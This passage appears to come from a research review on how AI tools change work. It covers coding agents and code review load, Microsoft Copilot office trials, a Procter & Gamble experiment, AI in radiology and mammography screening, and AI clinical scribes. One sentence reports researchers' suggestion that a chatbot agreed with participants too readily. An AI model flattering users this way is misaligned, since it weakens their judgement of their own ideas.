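METR's later figures rely on weaker methods. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. One likely reason for the gap is that people now do things that were not worth the effort before, such as building an interactive display for data they could have read in a table. If so, AI has changed which tasks people do as well as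 how long each one takes. But respondents estimated their own gains, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR (2026) also examined 5,305 agent sessions by seven of its own technical staff and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, which it regards as an upper limit on the real gain. Its newest work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns the speed of research at a whole company and is not a trial with developers.

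### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged code changes per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers first used Cursor and then mostly the coding agent Claude Code. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI.

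| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in the median change | 35 | 61 |
| Days per month with recorded activity | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Activity outside normal hours | 7% | 11% |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that software reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

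Output per active developer therefore rose 2.09 times. Very little of the rise came on the date of the order. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using a tool, relative to coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. In their preferred estimate, output rose by about 12% at first use and then grew as developers accumulated experience, measured by the lines of code AI had already written for them. At the level of use reached by April 2026, the two effects together multiplied output by 1.46 (1.12 for first use times about 1.3 for accumulated use).

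The remaining factor of about 1.4 applied to both users and non-users, mostly in early 2026. Better models and automated review could explain it, but so could something unrelated to AI. The estimate for accumulated use is also uncertain, because productive developers accumulate AI-written lines faster, so higher output may partly cause higher use. Developers chose when to start using AI, and when the researchers compared adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted it, the average gain from adoption fell to between 14% and 18% and was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

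Developers don't seem to have gamed the public target by splitting their work into smaller changes, which would have been the easiest way to do it. The median change grew longer, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer working time explains at most a fifth of the gain. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and changes per active day rose from roughly 1.5 to 2.9. As with chats per hour in customer service, we can't tell from the logs whether people were working more intensely. The share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, which is a clearer sign that work spread beyond the normal day.

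The gains were similar for junior and senior engineers but larger for managers, whose output rose by about 86% when they adopted AI. Some managers apparently resumed a task they had stopped doing when they were promoted. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase may be due to chance. This fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found among people working on mature projects.

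### Who reads the code

The number of code changes at the company rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. He et al. conclude that the load per reviewer roughly doubled, but they appear to have divided all changes, including those that no person reviewed, by the number of reviewers. Without those unreviewed changes, the load grew by closer to 60%.

The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. Software did much of the remaining reviewing. Human attention therefore did not keep pace with the amount of code, and most of the extra human reviewing was approval without comment.

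There was no visible sharp decline in code quality. The share of changes that were reverts, meaning they undid an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. The number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, but the total number of changes rose faster. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that works now but will be hard to change later.

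AI-written changes were harder to review when people did read them closely. Changes the company labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of revision.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. Completion and chat assistants raised the number of code changes by 5%, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, and agents raised it by 23%. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The numbers of finished projects and resolved tasks did not increase significantly.

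These firms and the one with the doubling order seem to have handled the extra code differently. When reviewers scrutinise more of it, skilled checking takes up more of the job and slows the release of software. Reviewing becomes quicker and less thorough when they approve more of the code and rely on automated checks. The tool alone does not determine which happens, because a firm that sets a target for merged changes gives its reviewers a reason to be quick.

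Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, put a number on the limit that human work sets. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with two equally weighted inputs,

output = (½ × AI input⁻³ + ½ × human input⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1 and the AI input doubles while the human input stays the same, output rises by only 21%. Without more human effort, output can never rise by more than 26%, however much AI the firm adds. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports a similar pattern in the study's data, where AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Further output therefore depends on the part of the job that remains human, at least until AI can do the reviewing well too.

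### One code change, from writing to reviewing

A hypothetical example shows how the developer's own work changes. A customer complains that exported invoices sometimes carry the wrong date.

Without AI, a developer reproduces the fault, follows the date through the code and finds a function that ignores time zones. She writes a correction and a test, and submits the change. A colleague reads it and asks whether the same function supplies dates to the tax report. She checks, and they both learn that it does. She revises the change, and he approves it.

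With a 2022-style completion tool, she still has to find the fault. When she types the first line of the correction, the tool suggests the next five, and she accepts or rejects them. She is already reviewing code, but only a few lines at a time, and she knows why each line is there because she decided what it had to do.

With an agent, she describes the complaint in a few sentences. The agent searches the code, edits several files, writes a test and runs it. Meanwhile she starts another agent on a different problem. When she comes back, she has to judge whether the finished change corrects the cause or only hides the symptom. To judge well she needs to know about the tax report, which she would once have discovered by tracing the fault herself. She can still trace it, but that uses up much of the time the agent saved.

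She then submits the change, and an automated reviewer suggests a clearer variable name. Her colleague, who has twice as many changes waiting as he had a year ago, sees that the tests passed and the software found nothing serious, and approves without comment. She may have relied on him to catch what she missed, while he assumed she had checked the code before submitting it, and neither of them knows that the tax report is now wrong.

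The developer's job in this example has become supervisory control. This doesn't necessarily take less skill, since finding a fault in someone else's plausible code can be harder than writing one's own. But she gets less practice at tracing faults, and developers would have to be tested without AI to find out whether they lose that skill. She can also check the code carelessly, because her approval moves the change forward regardless of how carefully she reviewed it.

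### Interest, understanding and strain

Activity records show well which tasks people do, when and with whom, but they show little about what the work is like. Hoffmann and colleagues had to rely on earlier surveys of what maintainers enjoyed to call the shift to coding welcome, and those maintainers were talking about writing code themselves. A developer who directs an agent to build three features may find this more interesting than building one by hand, or may miss the building, but the log shows three new features either way.

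Activity records also don't show how well developers understand the code. A reviewer who studies a change for an hour and finds nothing wrong leaves the same approval without comment as one who glances at it for ten seconds. In other research cited by He and colleagues, AI-generated code weakened developers' understanding and their sense of owning the code, but the data from He and colleagues' own study cannot be used to test this. Counts of code changes also leave out design discussions, meetings and mentoring, so a senior engineer who gave up an afternoon of teaching to approve twenty changes would look more productive.

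Activity records also don't show strain. The extra activity in the evenings may come from people who enjoy the new tools, fear missing the target, or started an agent before dinner and checked on it later. Developers who supervise agents can describe the difference in interviews, but the company's records show only when the code arrived.

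## Randomised trials in office work and writing

Most office workers have no single record of all their output comparable to a programmer's code repository. A project manager, for example, divides the day between email, meetings, documents and conversation, much of which leaves no usable record. The largest randomised trial of AI in such jobs used data from Microsoft, whose software many offices use for email, meetings and documents.

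### Less time on email

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, for about six months each, between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is separate from the GitHub Copilot that programmers use. It puts a language model inside Outlook (email), Teams (meetings) and Word (documents), where it can summarise a long email exchange, draft a reply or write up a meeting. Most participants seem to have been early- or mid-career professionals, such as analysts and project managers. Nobody had to use the tool. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft. Dillon and colleagues say the company reviewed the paper for privacy concerns but had no control over the results.

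In the November 2025 version of the paper, the 80% of workers who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the quantity or mix of people's tasks. The May 2025 version gives more detail:

| Measure | Average before the trial | Effect of being offered Copilot | Estimated effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
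| Hours a week on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Hours a week on email outside the working day | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Hours a week in email-free blocks of 30 minutes or more | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Email conversations answered per week | 13.6 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Hours a week in Teams meetings | 5.2 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Documents finished per week | 0.76 | no clear change | no clear change |
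| Hours from start to finish of a shared document | 288 | −42 | −73 |

Dillon and colleagues first estimated that each user saved three hours a week, then 3.6 and then two, partly because they changed who counted as a user between versions of the paper. The 3.6-hour estimate assumes that only people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved time. The offer turned only about 36 in every 100 workers into regular users, and together those 100 workers saved about 130 hours a week. If another 44 used the tool occasionally and saved one hour each, the regular users saved about 2.4 hours each instead of 3.6. The average saving of 1.3 hours across everyone offered the tool does not depend on who counts as a user.

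Workers with Copilot answered as many conversations as before, and no more slowly, so they were not simply neglecting their email. They opened about seven fewer messages a week, presumably because they read summaries instead. Some of the saved time may have gone into asking about messages in Copilot's separate chat window. That time is not included in Microsoft's records, which count email time only while someone is opening messages.

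Dillon and colleagues call the email-free blocks "concentration time", but a block can contain a meeting or a stream of chat messages. The measure shows that email interrupted people less, a modest reduction in task fragmentation. Email outside the working day fell by about 18 minutes a week among everyone offered the tool, which suggests slightly less intensification. By contrast, the share of activity outside normal hours rose at the software company whose managers ordered a doubling of output, a target that the Copilot trial did not have.

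The researchers found that tasks did not change, but they could not see the content of the documents and meetings they counted, so they would have missed a shift from writing reports to correcting Copilot's drafts. The records also do not show what people did with the time they saved.

### Why a personal tool can leave a job unchanged

Workers used Copilot most often in Teams, but they spent as long in meetings as before. One explanation is that people do more of a task when it becomes easier. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, suggests that automatic notes make live meetings more useful, so workers may move brainstorming into them instead of cutting back on meetings.

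Dillon and colleagues prefer coordination as the explanation. A worker can change how she handles her inbox without asking anyone. But suppose her team of eight meets every Monday to report progress. With Copilot she could skip the meeting and read the notes, but the other seven still expect her to report and answer questions. The team could replace the meeting with written updates only if all eight agreed. Changes in duties also depend on other people. If she drafts her section of a report in half the time, she doesn't become responsible for the whole report unless her manager reassigns it.

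Some details fit this account. Time in recurring meetings did not change, but workers offered Copilot were more likely to join a meeting late or leave early, which they could decide for themselves, though the increase was only half a percentage point from a base of 31%. The evidence against the first explanation is weaker, because a meeting can keep its length and guest list while people use the time differently.

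The trial also could not test coordination well. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences, and the median participant had one close colleague with Copilot. Dillon and colleagues found no significant differences between workers who had more such colleagues and those who had fewer, but even in the group with more, only 37% of close colleagues had access on average. The result therefore applies to firms that give a new tool to scattered individuals, and can't be used to predict what happens when a whole department gets one and its manager redesigns the jobs.

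Management probably has a large effect on how much workers use Copilot. Workers with licences used it in 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm predicted their use better than their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents did. Training or managers' instructions might explain the difference, but the researchers had no data on either.

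### Working across specialisms at Procter & Gamble

Procter & Gamble, which makes nappies, razors and other household goods, usually develops new product ideas in small teams of research and commercial staff. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run between May and July 2024, in which 791 of the company's employees spent a day on real problems from their own business units. The trial randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair of one research and one commercial specialist, and with or without a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Outside experts scored the proposals without knowing who had written them or how.

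Among people working alone without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI this difference largely disappeared. People working alone with AI also produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Compared with the proposals of people working alone without AI, theirs were roughly 10% better and the pairs' were roughly 6% better.

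The trial shows that the proposals became broader, but not that participants used a wider range of skills, which Hackman and Oldham call skill variety. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in what they submitted, so a researcher may have produced a sound marketing plan with little marketing knowledge of her own. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that someone can also keep a lot of the AI's text after much questioning and checking. To find out whether the researcher had learned anything, they would have had to give her a second problem without the AI.

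AI use may also have weakened people's judgement of their own ideas. Everyone wrote five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. Participants with AI were 9 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth, although their proposals were better on average. The researchers suggest that people may understand an idea less deeply when they develop it with AI, or that the chatbot agreed with them too readily.

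Participants rated their feelings before and after the task. Enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose 0.46 standard deviations more among people working alone with AI than among those working alone without it, a moderate effect. Working with a colleague but no AI added 0.27. Anxiety, frustration and distress fell with AI, but among pairs the drop was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences in seniority, experience and past AI use.

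Good results from one day with a new tool are weak evidence of its effects on a job, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants had also signed up to learn about generative AI, so those assigned to work without it may have been disappointed. They gave their first rating after being assigned to groups, so measuring changes from that rating excludes any initial disappointment, but not disappointment that built up during the day. Four of the authors worked for Procter & Gamble, and the company gave money to the Harvard institute where several of the others work.

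If one person with AI matches a pair without it, the company could assign half as many people to each problem, or it could keep the pairs and give them AI. About 15% of pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth, the highest share of any group, compared with 6% of people working alone without AI. The difference between pairs with and without AI could be due to chance.

### Who consults whom

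*Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026), a podcast summary from HCL Review, describes a trial with 316 employees in 42 teams. Employees given "grounded" AI, which draws on the firm's own knowledge, became more central in their firm's networks of collaboration and advice, meaning roughly that more working relationships ran through them. Specialists became more sought after, although AI that can supply a missing specialism might have led colleagues to stop consulting them. Generalists gained more in productivity, and satisfaction also rose.

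The two trials are compatible if the tools did different things. A general chatbot can tell a researcher how companies usually market razors. A system that knows the firm's own projects might help a specialist answer colleagues faster, or make her expertise easier to find. HCL Review gives no effect sizes and no evidence for either mechanism, so the result should be treated as a lead for further research.

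More requests for advice can also make a job worse. If a specialist used to answer five questions a day and now answers fifteen, her standing has risen, but her own work is interrupted more often. HCL Review recommends that firms manage this overload and reward people for sharing knowledge as well as for their own output.

### Writing experiments outside the workplace

The best-known evidence on AI and writing comes from an online experiment rather than a workplace. In early 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang paid 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, to do short writing tasks, such as drafting a press release or a delicate email. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT for the second task. They finished it in about 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work about 18% higher. The weaker writers gained most. Microsoft's *Generative AI in Real World Workplaces*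 (2024) cites an exception to this last pattern, a trial of an AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs in which the stronger businesses improved and the weaker ones did slightly worse.

Participants with ChatGPT also reported more satisfaction with the task. Many said they pasted in its text with little or no editing, so their satisfaction may reflect relief at finishing a chore quickly more than pleasure in writing. It is weak evidence of how people who write for a living under their own names would feel.

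The time savings were much smaller in real offices. In the Copilot trial, the average document took only about 3% less time from start to finish, a difference that could be due to chance. However, Noy and Zhang timed people working on one task, whereas the Copilot figure includes time a document may spend waiting for a colleague's comments, which faster drafting doesn't shorten.

Suqing Wu and co-authors (2025) studied what happens when people go back to working alone after using AI. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* reports four online experiments, again not field studies, with 3,562 participants. They did one short task with or without AI, then a different one without it. AI improved performance on the first task, but the benefit did not carry over to the second. People who had just used AI were also less motivated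 and more bored when they worked alone, even though they felt more in control.

Ordinary work may feel worse after people have done an easier version of it, as Zhang and Narayandas suggested for the meal-delivery agents. Their study makes the online result more believable because those agents were doing their real jobs. But an online task involves no career, colleagues or customers that would give participants other reasons to make an effort, and a session of less than an hour cannot show whether the boredom fades or builds over months.

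The design of a tool can also make people like it less while improving their work. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, asked 297 workers to write two professional briefs online with AI. For the first brief, one group also had on-screen controls that prompted them to state their goals and divide up the task before the AI wrote anything. This group wrote better briefs, both with the controls and afterwards without them. There was some evidence that they also remembered the topics better three days later. Yet they rated the AI as less helpful and more mentally demanding. Because everyone had AI, the experiment does not measure the effect of AI itself on writers. Its results are a reason to be careful with the satisfaction scores in the other trials, since people may prefer tools that require less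 thought.

### The materials-science paper that MIT disowned

In late 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student in economics, seemed to offer the evidence that these trials lack. It described a randomised rollout of an AI tool to scientists at a large company's materials laboratory and reported, among other things, a large fall in their job satisfaction. Newspapers covered the paper widely, and the prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it.

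Acemoglu and Autor later took concerns about the paper to MIT, which held a confidential internal review. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public discussion and said the author was no longer at the university. It did not explain what was wrong with the data, citing student privacy law. Acemoglu and Autor also said they had no confidence in the work.

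None of the paper's figures should therefore count as evidence, for or against its claims. Its report that scientists became unhappy has been discredited, but that doesn't show that AI made any scientists happier. Other work from that period still cites the paper. Dillon and colleagues name it among the early studies of real workplaces in one version of their Copilot study, dated May 2025, but leave it out of the version that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued that month, without giving a reason.

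## Trials in radiology and clinical note-taking

Radiologists diagnose disease from X-rays and other scans, and researchers can check their diagnoses by asking several experts for a verdict or by waiting to see which patients develop cancer. Radiology trials can therefore show when a professional was right to follow an AI's advice, unlike studies of most office work, where there is no agreed right answer. Many other doctors now have a different kind of AI tool, which listens to the consultation and drafts their notes.

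### AI predictions beside the X-ray

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether to treat or follow up. Every radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and some with both.

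The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that gives a probability for each condition. It was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used no clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet on average the radiologists were no more accurate with its predictions than without them, and they took about 4% longer. Access to the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions did move the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to them. With the predictions, they were more accurate when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

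### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement. Their model uses odds, meaning the probability that a patient has the condition divided by the probability that she does not:

log odds with AI = 0.88 × log odds without AI + 0.26 × log strength of the AI's evidence

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction multiplies the odds for an average patient. If the AI and the radiologist had independent evidence, the radiologist should give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated its prediction as an independent second opinion, although both were judging the same image.

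Suppose 15% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The AI, responding to the same shadow, gives 40%. If the AI's figure reflects only what she has already seen, she should stay at 30%, but under the formula she moves to 40%. Giving full weight to both would have taken her to 62%, so her neglect of the AI limits the harm from counting the shadow twice. If the AI had instead given 5%, she would have come down only to 26%. If the patient were healthy, the AI's 5% would have been much closer to the truth.

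The radiologists had studied fifty examples of the AI's output before they started, and offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. They might still learn to use such a tool over months of practice, which the experiment did not test. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites better results from a study in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate scans. AI assistance raised their accuracy from 0.882 to 0.916, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

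### One case, one reader

In the chest X-ray experiment, AI assistance neither saved time nor improved readings on average. Agarwal and colleagues therefore favour giving each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. They calculated the best division for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, at different costs of a missed diagnosis. If a missed case costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. When the cost is high enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI.

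This division would change the radiologist's day. She spends about 2.8 minutes on each patient, so 100 X-rays take her 4 hours 40 minutes. If the AI took 49 of them, the other 51 would take 2 hours 23 minutes at the same pace. They would probably take longer, because they would be the ones the AI was unsure about. More of her reading time would call for expert judgement, and she would have no advice. But the AI would select the X-rays she read, so she would know it had been unsure about each one. Agarwal and colleagues leave open how that knowledge might affect her reading.

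The saving would also be smaller in practice, because this calculation covers one condition at a time. If the AI is sure about a patient's lungs but unsure about her heart, a radiologist still has to open the X-ray.

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

A large Swedish trial tested a more cautious division of labour in live screening. Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammograms (breast X-rays), and two radiologists normally read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their scans read either this way or with AI support. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.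 The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

In one trial, radiologists using AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez (2026) reports these results in *Augmentation or erosion?* and notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

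The final analysis counted interval cancers because finding more cancers at screening does not prove that radiologists miss fewer dangerous ones. Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers as 82 and 93 and describes the result as fewer missed cancers, but the difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial had set 20% more as its acceptable limit, so it did show that the AI-supported method was not unacceptably worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers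 with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

MASAI tested the AI's sorting of scans and its marks on them together, so the results can't show whether the marks made individual radiologists better at spotting cancer. Workload fell because most scans had one reader instead of two.

### How the mix of scans changes

About 90% of scans in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The table shows the number of readings for 1,000 women, based on that share. Its last column shows a hypothetical case in which the AI clears every lower-risk scan alone.

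| Per 1,000 women | Two people read every scan | One person reads lower-risk scans, two read high-risk ones | AI alone clears lower-risk scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings of lower-risk scans | 1,800 | 900 | 0 |
| Readings of high-risk scans | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| All readings | 2,000 | 1,100 | 200 |
| High-risk share of readings | 10% | 18% | 100% |
| High-risk share of reading time, if these scans take twice as long | 18% | 31% | 100% |

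The total number of readings falls by 45% under the Swedish rule, close to the 44% in the trial. The number of high-risk readings stays the same, so they make up a larger share of the work, as hard chats do when AI answers the easy ones. Whether this intensifies a radiologist's work depends on the daily quota her employer sets. If she still reads 200 scans a day, she would see about 36 high-risk ones instead of 20. If her hospital cut her list to 110, she would still see 20 and have time left for other work.

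Even with 36 high-risk scans a day, most of what a radiologist reads would be normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes screening as the repetitive task of reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. The Swedish rule reduces the amount of this work without changing its nature. If the AI could clear scans alone, radiologists would have far fewer to read, but the reading would be more demanding.

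A single reader also has no colleague to catch what she misses, so it matters more that she doesn't simply accept the AI's view. In a mammography experiment that *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites, trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. When the AI wrongly downgraded a finding, experts were as easily misled as trainees. These readers trusted the AI too much, while those in the chest X-ray experiment gave it too little weight, so a warning to trust AI less would not suit every tool.

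### Burnout and demand

Researchers know much less about AI's effect on radiologists' exhaustion than about its effect on their accuracy. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, rates the evidence on imaging AI as very low certainty and mentions one study in which a detection tool added to the workload. In a 2024 European survey cited in the radiology review, 47% of respondents expected AI to increase their total reporting workload.

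This evidence does not show that AI causes or prevents burnout among radiologists. Comparing radiologists who use AI with those who don't would not establish an effect either, because the most overstretched departments may be the first to buy it. MASAI also cannot establish one, because the trial randomly assigned women, not radiologists.

Employers still want radiologists, although in 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them because AI would outperform them within five years. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that in 2025 American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, 4% more than the year before. Average pay was $520,000, over 48% higher than in 2015, and vacancy rates were at a record high.

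We cannot tell from these figures what would happen if AI read most scans alone, because it rarely does. By one 2024 estimate, only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and regulators and insurers have been reluctant to accept software that works without a doctor. Reading images is also only part of the job. It took 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals, although a reader of the article objected that the total included teaching, procedures and meals.

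Faster reading may also lead doctors to order more scans. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' productivity on CT scans rose by 98% within a year. Hospitals elsewhere went digital in the same period, and between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%. If AI has a similar effect, radiologists could spend the time it saves on each scan reading more scans.

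### Proposals to separate the roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the chest X-ray experiment, and the physician Eric Topol have proposed three ways to keep AI's work apart from the radiologist's. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarises their editorial:

- The AI works first, for example by collecting the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
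- The radiologist reads the scan first, and the AI then drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- A sorting system gives some cases to the AI, some to the radiologist and the rest to both.

If AI collected records and drafted reports, radiologists would still use their central skill, reading scans. If AI sorted the cases, it would take over some of that reading. Rajpurkar and Topol expect hospitals to mix these arrangements. A trauma centre might let AI review chest X-rays first overnight, but have the doctor go first when teaching. That order suits teaching because, according to the radiology review, an AI alert deprives trainees of the chance to examine a scan unprompted.

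The proposal still needs testing, and it includes a call for pilot programmes that measure radiologists' satisfaction as well as accuracy and efficiency. In trials of AI note-taking, researchers have already asked doctors how they feel about their work.

### Notes drafted from the consultation

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and writes a draft note, which the doctor checks and corrects. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a July 2026 review, identifies documentation and messages as the burden most strongly implicated in burnout. Scribes therefore let researchers test whether a job improves when AI takes over a task people dislike and leaves the central decisions to them.

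In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use one of two AI scribes or to work as usual. The trial ran from November 2024 to early January 2025.

| Change compared with usual working | Microsoft's DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (could be chance) | −9.5% |
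| Task load (scale 0 to 400) | −39.9 | −31.7 (could just be chance) |
| Work exhaustion (scale 0 to 4) | −0.32 | −0.23 (could just be chance) |
| Wider score for burnout, stress and working conditions (scale 10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.8 | +2.7 |

Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so these results measure the effect of being offered a scribe. If Nabla saved time only in the 29.5% of visits where doctors used it, and notes for all visits normally take equally long, it cut the time spent on those notes by about a third. That estimate would be too high if doctors chose to use Nabla for visits that needed longer notes.

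DAX saved doctors no detectable time, but their well-being improved at least as much as that of doctors using Nabla. Writing a note from memory may be more tiring than the time it takes suggests. However, the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, and those without one may have been disappointed. Well-being was also a secondary outcome, and Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm the results. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* adds that the trial was short and covered only one academic centre.

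In a second trial, Afshar, Baumann and colleagues (2025) gave AI scribes to 66 doctors and other practitioners at UW Health in Wisconsin. The practitioners received the scribes in three randomly chosen waves of 22, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Consultant360 reports that they became less exhausted and less disengaged from other people, and spent less time on notes, but their professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. The July 2026 review also mentions a randomised comparison of two scribes in which burnout and note time both fell.

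Karasek's model and Hackman and Oldham's model would both predict lower exhaustion without a clear rise in fulfilment. A scribe reduces the demands of the job, but it gives doctors no new skills to use and no more say over how they treat patients. However, a trial of 66 people could easily have missed a small gain in fulfilment.

### Minutes saved and evenings at the computer

The largest study of AI scribes was not randomised, but it had a comparison group. Becker's reports in *AI scribes underdeliver on cutting down after hours charting* that it covered 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. Adopters spent about 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a fall of 10%, but their use of the electronic record outside working hours did not change significantly. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the investigators, says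 in Healthcare in Europe that such modest savings are unlikely to explain the whole change in burnout, a view that fits the result for DAX.

Studies without a comparison group have been more encouraging. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days of using an AI scribe, and they spent less time on notes after hours. But some of the clinicians with burnout might have recovered without the scribe, and enthusiasm for a new tool can fade after a month.

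Clinicians' own estimates of time saved can also mislead. In another pilot, reported in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most users said the scribe saved them hours a week outside the clinic. Computer logs showed that frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Burnout did not change significantly. The survey covered everyone, not only frequent users, so the two time figures are not exactly comparable, but the gap resembles the one among the software developers who believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

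Results may also differ between clinics. The 2026 meta-analysis combined the burnout studies and calculated the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, and that range included zero.

Scribes also create the new task of checking their drafts. In the Los Angeles trial, doctors reported that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally" with both tools. A doctor who has just seen the patient can correct a wrong dose from memory, which makes this supervisory control easier than reviewing another person's code. It becomes harder if she waits until evening, after seeing twenty more patients.

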